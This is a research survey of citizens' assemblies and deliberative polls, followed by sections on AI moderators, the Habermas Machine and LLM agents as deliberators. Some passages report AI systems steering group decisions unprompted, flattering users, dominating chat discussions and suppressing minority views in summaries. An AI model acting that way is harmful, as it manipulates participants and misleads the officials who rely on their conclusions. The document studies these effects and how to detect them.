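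Ireland has held several assemblies, usually with new members each time. The Convention on the Constitution, which sat from 2012 to 2014, combined 66 citizens with 33 politicians and recommended same-sex marriage, which 62 percent of voters approved in a 2015 referendum. An assembly of 99 citizens then spent five weekends on abortion and recommended broad legalization, and in 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by 66 percent to 34. These results suggest that a small group can anticipate what the public will accept after a long campaign.

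Other Irish recommendations did badly in referendums. On the day voters approved same-sex marriage, 73 percent rejected the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents. In 2024, voters rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of an assembly on gender equality. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, so the vote was not a clean test of the assembly's judgment.

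Choosing new members for each assembly protects against one kind of drift, because no group has years to develop its own assumptions. But the civil servants and the format can stay the same, so a bias in the procedure could recur in every assembly. Replacing members can also introduce errors. In 2018, the Irish assembly removed seven replacement members after learning that a recruiter had not followed the rules for random selection.

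### Bodies that never finish

A few governments have made their assemblies permanent. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a council of 24 citizens has chosen topics for short citizens' assemblies since 2019. Its members come from earlier assemblies and serve for 18 months. A third of them leave every six months, so newcomers always join a majority with experience on the council. Paris has had a standing assembly of 100 residents since 2021.

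Most research on these bodies covers recruitment and how politicians respond to recommendations. To detect drift, researchers would need to ask each new cohort the same private questions when it arrives and when it leaves. If every cohort arrives with roughly the public's views and leaves with those of earlier cohorts, members may be learning the same facts or adopting the same habits. Comparing them with people who received the briefings but never met the older members would help distinguish these explanations.

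A 1961 laboratory experiment suggests what rotation might do. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell asked people in a dark room how far a point of light was moving. The light was still, but people alone in the dark usually see it move about four inches. Assistants posing as participants said 15 or 16 inches, and real participants followed them. The researchers then replaced the group one person at a time. The exaggerated estimates lasted for four or five generations of participants after the last assistant left, shrinking with each one. Rotation eventually removed the false belief because every newcomer could look at the light. Newcomers to a citizens' assembly cannot check what they are told about a pension system as directly.

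### How a sponsor can shape the outcome

British Columbia's premier told his party's legislators to stay away from the assembly, and they mostly did. But the government had other ways to affect the result. It defined the question, and a committee of legislators approved the senior staff. The government also required 60 percent of the vote for any change and spent little on explaining the proposal. In polls shortly before the referendum, two thirds of respondents knew little or nothing about the proposal.

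The journalist Charles Campbell (2024) reports in *The Magic That Happens at Citizens' Assemblies* that 57.69 percent voted in favor, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. A simple majority rule would have let the province change its voting system. The government held another referendum in 2009, and support fell to 39 percent.

In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149 within days, and a later law weakened others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their work about 3 out of 10 on average.

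Such decisions can be made in good faith, since a government may think that a new voting system should need more than a bare majority. But a sponsor who can set the threshold, the budget or the wording after seeing a recommendation can block one it dislikes and still take credit for consulting the public. Lang suggests fixing the rules for funding a public information campaign before an assembly decides. The same precaution would work for the threshold and the wording.

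### Do extra days change more minds?

The best comparison of different lengths of deliberation comes from the Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in Oregon in 2010. In each review, 20 to 24 citizens study an upcoming ballot measure, question its supporters and opponents, and write a page of findings for other voters. The first four reviews lasted five days. To save money, the organizers cut later ones to three and a half days, usually counted as four.

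Researchers surveyed 318 panelists in fifteen reviews held between 2010 and 2018. On a five-point scale from strong support to strong opposition, panelists in the five-day reviews reported moving 1.42 points on average, compared with 1.12 in the shorter ones. The five-day panelists were also more confident that they had learned enough to decide (4.83 out of 5, against 4.57). Both groups rated the quality of the discussion about equally.

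All four longer reviews were official, and the state mailed their findings to every voter. Most of the shorter reviews were pilots without official status, and panelists may think harder when their work counts. The published averages allow a rough correction for this difference.

| Type of review | Number of reviews | Panelists | Average change of opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, five days | 4 | 96 | 1.42 |
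| Official, about four days | 3 | 60 | about 1.24 |
| Pilot, about four days | 8 | 162 | 1.09 |

Among official reviews, the difference is only about 0.18 points, and it is based on seven panels that studied different measures. Researchers usually asked panelists at the end to recall their initial opinions, but in 2014 they asked beforehand, which produced larger changes. All the 2014 reviews were short, so the average for short reviews is probably too high and the true difference is probably larger.

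The researchers wondered whether panels reach a turning point between the fourth and fifth day. Panelists who thought the analysis more rigorous changed their minds slightly less in the shorter reviews and more in the longer ones. A thorough but rushed discussion might make people cautious. This is only a guess, because there were only four long reviews, and the data don't cover a process that lasts months. Greater change also isn't necessarily better, because panelists also have an extra day to be swayed by pressure from one another.

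### Ten months after America in One Room

By the end of America in One Room, the 2019 deliberative poll in Dallas, participants' views had shifted a lot, often toward the other party. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of the participants and the control group in July 2020. Each person's score is the average of their answers on the 26 most divisive proposals, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

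| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | About 30% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | About 15% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | About 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | Nearly all |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | About a third |

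The two largest shifts, on immigration and foreign policy, mostly disappeared. The small shift on health care lasted, but the pandemic had begun in the meantime and may have influenced opinions. When Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with the control group, there appeared to be no lasting effect on policy opinions overall.

Affective polarization, or dislike of the other party, also returned. Participants left Dallas feeling warmer toward the other side, but a year later their feelings had mostly reverted, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a summary by the project's researchers. Fishkin and colleagues point out that election campaigns usually make partisans dislike each other more, and the 2020 campaign was especially bitter.

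### Why their votes still differed

In October 2020, just over a year after the weekend, 59.5 percent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, a lead of 28 points. In the control group, which had not attended, the figures were 44.6 and 40.8 percent, a lead of 4 points.

Much of that difference probably existed before the Dallas weekend. The participants were better educated than the control group and included fewer Republicans. Their average policy score also started 0.33 points more liberal, which is more than the 0.27 points the weekend moved them. To try to correct for this, Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to build a model that predicted a person's vote from party, background, policy opinions and feelings about both candidates in 2019, then applied it to the participants. The predictions were accurate for most people but underestimated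 support for Biden among those who had scored between 3 and 5, slightly left of center. That underestimate is better evidence of an effect than the 28-point lead, although no model can fully adjust for whatever makes a person willing to spend a long weekend discussing politics.

The researchers explain the result as a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. Ten months later, they were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They had not learned this by the end of the weekend, so they must have picked it up later on their own. Many people in the 3-to-5 range had paid little attention to politics before. If the weekend made them more likely to act on the mildly liberal views they already held, their votes could change even though their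 opinions had returned to where they started.

The estimates only partly support this explanation. Following the campaign more closely raised the probability of intending to vote by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, greater confidence in one's opinions by 1.2 points and greater knowledge by 0.9 points. The policy shift during the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by an estimated 1.8 points, or nearly 5 among people in the 3-to-5 range. These effects are small beside a 15-point difference in Biden's share. The method also assumes that nothing else influenced both engagement and voting. A participant whose sister ran for the city council in 2020, for example, might have followed the news and voted because of her campaign rather than the weekend in Dallas.

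Fournier and his colleagues, who studied assemblies that lasted far longer than a weekend, were less hopeful. According to French, they concluded that participation makes people more informed and more interested but does not otherwise make them better citizens. Those two effects cover most of what Fishkin and colleagues measured, so the two teams disagree more about how to describe the evidence than about the evidence itself.

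### The online climate poll

In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2025) followed up a later deliberative poll on climate and energy. In 2021, 962 Americans discussed the subject online in 104 small groups, while a control group of 661 only answered the questions. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always toward doing more about climate change.

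The researchers surveyed both groups again in October 2022, before the congressional elections. Among participants, those who called climate important to their vote were much more likely to want a Democratic Congress. In the control group, the importance of climate made hardly any difference. Participation did not affect how crime or threats to democracy influenced people's preferences, and the groups had not discussed those issues. This suggests that the discussion had an effect specific to climate and did not just make people more partisan.

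The result does not show that participants kept their new opinions on climate policy. The effect was also reversed among participants who did not consider climate important, who were 23 percent less likely to favor a Democratic Congress than similar people who had not taken part. The discussions may have helped people vote according to their priorities, as the researchers hoped, but they also made climate a sharper dividing line between voters.

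### What people choose to read afterward

What people learn in deliberation may last longer than their changes of opinion. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* reports that participants in a Danish deliberative poll on joining the euro still remembered what they had learned three months later, including arguments they disagreed with. What people read afterward also matters, because someone who goes back to one-sided news will hear mostly the old arguments again.

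A Finnish experiment tested whether deliberation makes people more open to opposing arguments. In May 2020, the city of Turku consulted 171 residents about traffic in the city center. They received balanced information, then talked online for three hours in moderated groups. Before and after, each person saw eight headlines, four favorable to private cars and four unfavorable, and said which articles they would read. The researchers scored the choices from −8 (only articles that contradict the person's opinion) to +8 (only articles that support it). The average was 1.01 before the discussion and 1.05 after it, so the participants' confirmation bias, their preference for information they agree with, did not fall. People with more extreme opinions were more biased both times.

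Three hours may be too short to change a habit. The test was also limited, since it asked people what they would like to read and did not record what they read or how carefully. But the participants' opinions did change during the event, so a discussion can change someone's view on cars without changing how they look for information about them.

### Two explanations for a return to old views

One explanation is that the weekend produced an artificial shift that wore off. Participants were away from home in a pleasant hotel, among polite strangers, with a moderator who encouraged openness, and they may have given answers that suited the setting. If so, the July 2020 survey recorded what they really thought, while the September 2019 survey mainly recorded the effect of the setting.

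Fishkin and colleagues favor the opposite explanation, that participants reached considered judgments in Dallas, then went home to their usual news, friends and a fierce campaign, and gradually forgot the arguments that had persuaded them. They add that an event meant to advise a government has served its purpose if it records what people think when they are well informed, whether or not those opinions last. This defense is fair if the judgments were sound, but participants' return toward their earlier opinions does not show whether they were.

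Both explanations could be partly true. Some people may also have changed their minds for good reasons between the surveys. A participant who had come to favor foreign trade in 2019 might have turned against it in 2020 after seeing hospitals run out of imported masks.

The timing of the return would help explain it. If social pressure caused the original shift, much of that shift should disappear within days of people leaving the group, before any campaign could reverse it. If the campaign caused the return, opinions should hold for a while and then slip, fastest among people who followed partisan news and on the issues the candidates argued about most. Surveys after one week, one month and three months would help distinguish these explanations, but Fishkin and colleagues had none between the end of the weekend and the following July.

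A reminder would be a stronger test. Three months after an event, researchers could send a randomly chosen half of the participants the arguments for and against from their original briefing, with no moderator or group discussion. If the reminded half returned to the opinions they held at the end of the event and the other half did not, forgetting would be the more likely cause. If the reminder changed nothing, the earlier opinions probably depended on the group setting. The control group should receive the same reminder, because the briefing may favor one side.

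Researchers could also invite the participants back to deliberate on the same issues in new groups, with new moderators and a new briefing. Considered judgments should stay roughly the same, while a shift that depended on a particular group or moderator should come out differently.

Some of this work needs no new event, because Fishkin and colleagues have posted their data. Anyone could calculate Kendall's tau, which measures how closely people keep their order, between the first survey and the one ten months later. If tau is about the same for participants as for the control group, most participants probably went back to their old answers. If it is clearly lower for participants, the average went back to its old level but individuals did not, and the weekend had a lasting effect on opinions that can't be seen in the averages.

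## Using AI to moderate or prepare human discussion

A deliberative poll needs a trained moderator for every dozen or so participants, and few organizers can pay for that over many months. Software can do part of the work for much less. It can also do things no moderator has time for, such as talking to every participant alone before the group meets. Researchers have tried AI and other software in four roles.

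| Role | What the software does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Timekeeper | Gives out turns to speak and moves the group through its agenda | During the discussion |
| Mediator | Reads everyone's opinions and drafts a statement or summary for the group | During a live discussion, or between rounds of writing |
| Supplier of missing arguments | Adds points that nobody in the group has made | During the discussion |
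| Private partner | Questions one person, or argues with them | Before the discussion |

A timekeeper can affect opinions only indirectly, through who speaks and for how long. In the other three roles, the software shows participants its own words about the topic, so it can also persuade them.

### Stanford's automated timekeeper

The two Meta polls and the college event analyzed in *Beyond Polarization* all ran on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform. Its builders, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. Groups of about 8 to 15 people talk by video, and nobody chairs the meeting.

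A participant who wants to talk clicks a button and gets 45 seconds. Anyone who clicks while somebody else is speaking joins a queue visible to the whole group, and a person who has just spoken can rejoin only at the back. Participants can interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock. The builders also tried a queue that shared time slightly more equally, but they preferred the simple one because people could see how it worked.

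If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software sends everyone a message inviting them to speak. It sends a private one to anyone who has been silent for about three minutes. An AI model follows the transcript to identify the argument the group has discussed least, and some of the messages quote it. The argument always comes from the agenda, which the organizers have already checked. The group can vote to move to the next topic, and the software moves on automatically once a topic has run 20 percent over its time. When the software detects abusive language, it polls the other members and alerts a human supervisor.

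The platform does not summarize, correct or reword what anybody says, so it cannot steer a group in the ways a human moderator might without noticing. But it also cannot ask a good follow-up question. Its messages point people only to arguments already on the agenda, so they do little to draw out facts that only one participant knows.

In Finland, Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. A later experiment in Nepal, where groups used audio only, found mostly the same result. This is good evidence that software can replace a moderator who mainly keeps order, as moderators in deliberative polls do.

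The queue limits how long each turn lasts, but it does not guarantee equal speaking time, because some people press the button more often than others. Kim found that men spoke for longer than women in a poll run on this platform.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding through reasoned argument. The people who use it never talk to one another. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

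1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts. The software counts these predicted rankings as votes.
4. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and then write critiques of the winner.
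5. The software uses the opinions and the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank those. Finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The predicted election in step 3 matters most. Suppose three members of a group want to lower the voting age and two do not. Draft A supports the change, draft B rejects it, and draft C proposes trying it in local elections first. Two of the supporters would rank the drafts A, C, B, and the third would rank them C, A, B. The two opponents would rank them B, C, A. The software compares the drafts in pairs. C beats A by three votes to two, because the third supporter and both opponents prefer it. C also beats B by three to two, so C wins. If the third supporter had preferred A to C, A would have beaten both other drafts by three to two, and the opponents would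 not have got a compromise.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system with 5,734 participants. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The margin was modest, with slightly more than 56 percent preferring the AI's statement, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The software's more obvious advantage is speed, since it needs seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

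Groups were also less divided after using the system, while groups whose members only read one another's opinions were not (Tessler and colleagues). So the convergence came from something in the mediation other than learning what the others thought. Perhaps members found a position in the statements that they had not considered, or perhaps they moved toward a statement because it was presented as the group's view. The researchers found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and shifts in opinion toward that bias, which is reassuring, although a test of this kind can miss a small effect.

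The 2026 review adds two findings from the original data. First, most of the system's advantage came from the predicted election, and a small model trained for that task predicted people's rankings better than a large general-purpose one. Second, the initial statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave the minority too much weight, possibly because members who dislike a draft have more to write about it and so give the software more changes to make.

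Extra attention to objections is useful if the group wants a text that everyone can live with, but a government that reads the text as a record of what the group thinks will overestimate the opposition. The imbalance also rewards exaggeration. The reviewers, who include several of the system's designers, warn that people who use the system repeatedly may learn to misstate their opinions to get a better result.

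### A summarizer inside a live discussion

The Habermas Machine works on written opinions between rounds, but an AI mediator can also join a live conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put 879 people into groups of three to divide real money among charities. Each group did this three times, with three different charities and five minutes of text chat each time. The total donation was $7,200, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where it went.

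In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, each group had one round without AI, one with an AI that summarized the discussion, and one with an AI that looked for problems, such as people agreeing without giving reasons, and asked questions about them. Neither AI significantly increased agreement, partly because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion.

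The AI did change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget in groups with the questioning AI than in groups without AI, and 3.8 points less in groups with the summarizing AI. Each round had three charities, so the average share was 33 percent, and a charity with that share would lose about a sixth of its money from a 5.5-point drop. Nobody had told the AI to favor or oppose any charity.

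After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggested that the AI often anchored the group by repeating one member's unusual proposal in a neat summary, which gave members a number to start from. This explanation fits the summarizing AI best, but the questioning AI caused the larger shift, so something else probably contributed. The researchers had not planned the analysis of individual charities in advance, and they call it exploratory.

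Participants preferred the rounds with AI, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But members' message counts were about as unequal with AI as without it, and groups wrote slightly fewer messages with AI. In the smaller experiment, where three companies' models received only a basic instruction to help the group agree, one model wrote about 540 words in each five-minute discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. People also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI steered the result. The experiments ran in November 2025, and companies have since released much stronger models, which may steer groups less or steer them more persuasively.

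### Voicing the views that nobody holds

Mixed seating brings missing arguments into a group by adding people who hold them. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus or Diversity?*, tested whether an AI could supply such arguments to a group that has already formed. They sorted more than 12,000 answers to a Dutch climate survey by type of respondent and had a language model write a profile of each type. During a discussion, their "deliberative" AI picked the type whose views were most clearly missing, showed the group a card introducing a person of that type, and raised objections from that person's point of view, with evidence from documents the researchers had collected. A "supportive" AI used the same documents but summarized the discussion and proposed compromises.

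Groups of four discussed two policies, mandatory energy improvements for homes and more wind farms in the North Sea. Each group discussed one policy with one AI and the second policy with the other AI, in varying order. Each 15-minute session had five rounds, in which members chatted for two and a half minutes and then read the AI's message for half a minute.

With the deliberative AI, fewer people moved further in the direction their group already leaned, and most groups became more moderate. With the supportive AI, two of the four groups became more extreme, most clearly one in which three of the four members opposed the policy at the start. Participants also rated the deliberative AI higher than the supportive AI for bringing in new arguments (5.17 vs. 3.98) and for making it easier to disagree with the group (4.50 vs. 3.86).

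The experiment is too small to settle anything, with only 16 students from one master's course in four groups. If every group were equally likely to move either way, two out of four becoming more extreme would be the most common result. Even if all four groups had become more moderate with the deliberative AI, that would happen by chance once in 16 times. The researchers report no effect sizes or significance tests for polarization, and they call their findings descriptive. The experiment also included no discussion without AI, so the results cannot show whether the supportive AI made groups more extreme or merely failed to prevent it.

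The idea still deserves a larger test, because it follows from what is known about lopsided argument pools. A summary of a one-sided discussion will also be one-sided. It repeats the group's arguments in a tidier form, similar to the reuse of arguments that strengthened polarization in the experiments by Brauer and colleagues.

An AI that disagrees with the group can also help members who are afraid to disagree themselves. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with groups of senior and junior members. When the AI posted counterarguments, junior members were more satisfied and felt less marginalized. In another version, juniors could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted among its own arguments. This hid who had written them, but the juniors felt less ownership of their contributions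 and could feel less safe. Seniors often discounted whatever the AI wrote. An objection that the group ignores may leave the dissenter worse off than before, so a moderator should ask the group to answer it.

### Thinking with a chatbot first

The chatbot experiment by Li and colleagues mainly tested whether talking to a chatbot beforehand improved a group discussion, though it also measured when people changed their opinions. The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral, reply in two or three sentences, and help people separate what they knew from what they assumed. It also asked people to imagine how an opponent would reason.

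The researchers scored each message with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed to rate parliamentary debates. It awards points for giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. Groups whose members had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched an unrelated video, so about 62 percent of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. Writing answers to similar questions alone produced no clear improvement, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did.

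The same language model acted as the chatbot and scored the messages, so it may have favored the kind of reasoning it had just encouraged. Its scores agreed well with those of another model and with human ratings of 108 messages, but a larger set of human ratings would be more convincing.

The benefit rose to 0.38 standard deviations in groups that contained both supporters and opponents of the policy. One-sided groups showed no detectable benefit, but there were only 88 of them, split among three conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. If the result holds, using a chatbot before the meeting helps least in like-minded groups, which most need help. Participants who had used the chatbot also converged most during the discussion. The gap between the most distant opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 after the video.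 This could be because participants had better arguments or because they arrived in a more agreeable mood.

A chatbot can also argue with people instead of questioning them. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) studied 527 American Democrats and Republicans. Most argued with a chatbot about an issue such as postal voting, typically for about 16 minutes, and 58 wrote an essay alone. The researchers randomly assigned people to argue for or against their own view, and the chatbot took the other side. They invited participants back two weeks later to do the same with a new topic.

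| | Argued for their own view, so the chatbot opposed it | Argued against their own view, so the chatbot defended it |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | Larger drop in dislike of the other side (by 0.21 standard deviations) and larger move toward the other side's position (by 0.20) | Smaller changes on both measures |
| Two weeks later | The drop in dislike had disappeared | A small rise (0.17) in how readily people said they take others' perspectives |

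The researchers had expected the opposite immediate result, because students in classroom debates become less polarized when they argue against their own side. They suggest that people softened their views because they heard a good case for the other side, and that in these conversations the chatbot made that case only when it was the opponent.

The later effects are less certain. Only 350 people completed both sessions, and women and Republicans were more likely to drop out. The second session measured feelings about opponents on a different issue, so the return of dislike does not prove that people forgot the first conversation. The researchers had not planned the analysis that found the delayed rise in perspective-taking. Still, the quick return of dislike resembles the one after America in One Room.

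### One moderator for every group

Human moderators make different mistakes from one another. If twenty moderators each unintentionally push their groups, typically by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with some pushing one way and some the other, the errors mostly cancel and the whole event shifts by about 0.01. If one AI with a bias of 0.05 runs all twenty groups, the whole event shifts by 0.05. Comparing the groups will not reveal this shift, because they have all moved together.

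*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that language models from several popular families introduced systematic slants when they drafted or improved people's texts on a wide range of contested topics. In simulations, these slants grew as people influenced one another through a network. The simulations do not measure effects on real users, but slants could grow in a similar way in a deliberation, where people read the AI's text and then talk to each other.

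An organizer could randomly assign groups to different companies' models, which would reveal a slant found in only one of them. The models may share a slant, though, so some groups should have a human moderator or a simple timekeeper instead. In the charity experiment, the researchers detected steering only because they could compare rounds with each AI to rounds without one.

### Flattery

Language models tend to agree with the people they talk to, partly because their developers train them on ratings from users, who like agreement. In a deliberation, this would strengthen the opinions people arrived with. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that good deliberation requires equal voice and reasoned justification, which can clash with people's preference for validation and avoiding conflict.

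The study by Zhu and colleagues comes close to testing flattery, though none of these experiments did so directly. Participants argued against their own view while a fluent chatbot defended what they really believed. Afterward they reported less understanding of the other side than people who had made the same argument alone in an essay, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. The researchers think that articulate support for their opinions discouraged people from reconsidering them. The essay group was small, and about 17 percent of those told to argue against their own view did not do so.

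The neutral chatbot in the experiment by Li and colleagues avoided this because the researchers wrote its instructions carefully, and they warn that their results do not apply to ordinary commercial chatbots. Satisfaction surveys are unlikely to reveal that a chatbot is flattering people. Participants in Parisi and colleagues' experiments liked AI that did not make their discussions more equal or more likely to end in agreement. Organizers should judge a chatbot by what people can do afterward, such as stating the other side's case fairly.

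### Statements that hide dissent

A well-written summary can make a divided group look united. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. The summaries consistently underrepresented minority views and depended on the order in which the models received the opinions. The researchers scored the summaries with a model trained on human ratings. Its scores correlated only moderately with those ratings (about 0.48), but much better than the scores of general-purpose models did.

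The summarizers gave minorities too little weight, whereas the Habermas Machine gave them too much. The procedure probably explains the difference. The summarizers read hundreds of opinions once, and nobody could object to the result. In the Habermas Machine, four or five people read the draft and criticized it. An organizer who uses AI to summarize opinions should therefore show the draft to the people it describes, especially those who disagree with it, before anyone else sees it.

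Larger groups make this harder. For 1,000 people, Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose forming 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, combining the statements of ten tables at a time, and then combining those results. Participants could check the text at every level. But if two people at each table hold the same view and every table's statement leaves it out, the final text will omit a view held by 200 people, and nobody working at the higher levels will know.

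Some critics object to the goal of finding the most acceptable wording. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes the philosopher Volpe's argument that a system with this goal may undermine deliberation, because Habermas never argued that discussion should aim at consensus. Part of this objection concerns settings that designers can change. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* that an organizer could instruct the Habermas Machine to describe where people disagree. The software could then report that a group wants more housing near the station, that six members accept taller buildings and four do not, and what each side's main reason is. Such a report is less satisfying to sign than a joint statement, but it gives a city council more information.

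All of these tools still require people to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) treats human attention as a limit that AI mediators don't remove, and addresses it by giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them.

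## Using AI systems as the deliberators

If language models are to deliberate on people's behalf, an organizer needs to know whether a group of models changes its views as a human group does. Researchers also want to know, because simulated discussions cost little and they can run the same one under dozens of different rules. In these experiments each participant is an "agent", a copy of a language model with its own instructions and record of the conversation.

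### Opinion change as averaging

Most researchers compare the agents with averaging models that social scientists developed for people. In the simplest, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each member gives every member's view a weight, including their own, and the weights add up to 1. In each round, a member's new view is the weighted average of everyone's current views.

Suppose three agents rate a plan for a new bridge from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). A starts at 0.5, B at 0.6 and C at 0.9. A and B each give 0.6 weight to their own view and 0.2 to each of the others. C gives 0.8 to its own view and 0.1 to each of the others. A's view after one round is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.60.

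| Agent | Start | After one round | After two rounds | End, with averaging only | End, with attachment to first views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.725 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.725 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.68 |

All three agents end at 0.725. C counts for half of that result, and A and B for a quarter each, because C gives the others so little weight. The group leaned in favor at the start and ended further in favor, so it polarized, although no agent offered an argument. Friedkin argued in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization* (1999) that unequal influence within groups routinely produces such shifts.

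A weighted average always falls between the lowest and highest numbers in it, so none of the three agents can go above 0.9 or below 0.5, however long they continue.

In DeGroot's model every connected group eventually agrees, which real groups often fail to do. In 1990 the sociologist Noah Friedkin and his colleague Eugene Johnsen published a version in which people stay attached to their first view. Each member has a susceptibility, s, between 0 and 1:

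new view = s × (weighted average of current views) + (1 − s) × own first view

In the last column of the table, s is 0.5 for every agent. The agents move closer together but never agree. They cannot leave the starting range, because each agent's first view lies inside it. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that experiments with small and medium-sized human groups have supported this model, unlike many other models of opinion.

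Language models sometimes fit Friedkin and Johnsen's formula too. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had five copies of a model discuss an invented question, "What kind of person is Noah?", for 20 rounds. The agents started with attitudes from strongly negative to strongly positive, and software scored the tone of each message. In four of the five models they tried, attitudes moved largely as the formula predicts. Average susceptibility ranged from 0.82 to 0.98, so the agents gave their first views little weight. However, the researchers instructed the agents in every round to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to an instruction to average.

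### Agents that leave the starting range

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found behavior that neither formula allows. Three copies of a model read a list of symptoms, and each gave probabilities for its five most likely diagnoses. In each of five more rounds, every copy saw its own last answer and one other copy's, then answered again. The researchers ran ten cases three times with each of three models and tracked the probability the copies gave to the correct disease.

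In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, that probability rose from 0.60 to 0.93, well above any agent's first answer.

| Model | Runs that left the starting range by more than 0.10 | Average overshoot | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.22 | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.08 | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.07 | 57% |

The difference between the models depends on the threshold. If an overshoot of 0.02 counts as leaving the range, all three models left it in about three quarters of their runs.

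Pokharel and Dantu explain the overshoot by adding a hidden anchor, a view that the model's training inclines it toward. (This differs from the stray numbers that anchor people's estimates.) In their formula, a and b measure the strength of the two pulls:

new view = old view + a × (neighbor's view − old view) + b × (anchor − old view)

If an agent and its neighbor are both at 0.60, the neighbor doesn't move the agent. But an anchor at 0.95 with b = 0.34 moves the agent to 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.35, or about 0.72. If the anchor is the agent's own first answer, the formula works like Friedkin and Johnsen's.

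The anchors pulled about equally hard in all three models, but Llama's usually lay well outside the starting range, while the others' lay close to it. A formula with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits old data better, so the researchers fitted theirs to two runs of each case and used it to predict the third. For Llama, the formula with a hidden anchor explained 44 percent of the variation in the agents' moves, against about 5 percent for the simpler formulas. It did not improve the average prediction for Qwen and made it much worse for gpt-oss. As Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge, the evidence for hidden anchors therefore comes from one model. They also inferred the anchors from the answers rather than looking for them inside the model.

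A group can reasonably end up outside the range of its members' starting views. If two doctors examine different evidence and each becomes 70 percent sure of a diagnosis that started at even odds, together they should be about 84 percent sure. But copies of one model reading the same symptoms have little separate evidence to combine, so their agreement justifies much less extra confidence. Llama's answers moved the most and were right least often.

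### Changing views with nobody to talk to

Agents also change their answers without any discussion. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents reconsidered exam questions on which they had disagreed, without seeing one another's answers, and about 37 percent of the 5,200 answers changed. An experiment that counted every change after a debate as social influence would wrongly include changes like these.

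Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) used a no-discussion control for this reason in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*. They formed groups of ten agents, all copies of the same model, and gave each a one-sentence character, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical. In each of 20 rounds, every agent wrote a statement about subsidies for electric cars, read the others' statements, and answered six questions that placed it between −1 and +1. Agents in the control answered the same questions each round and could see their own earlier answers, but didn't write or read statements.

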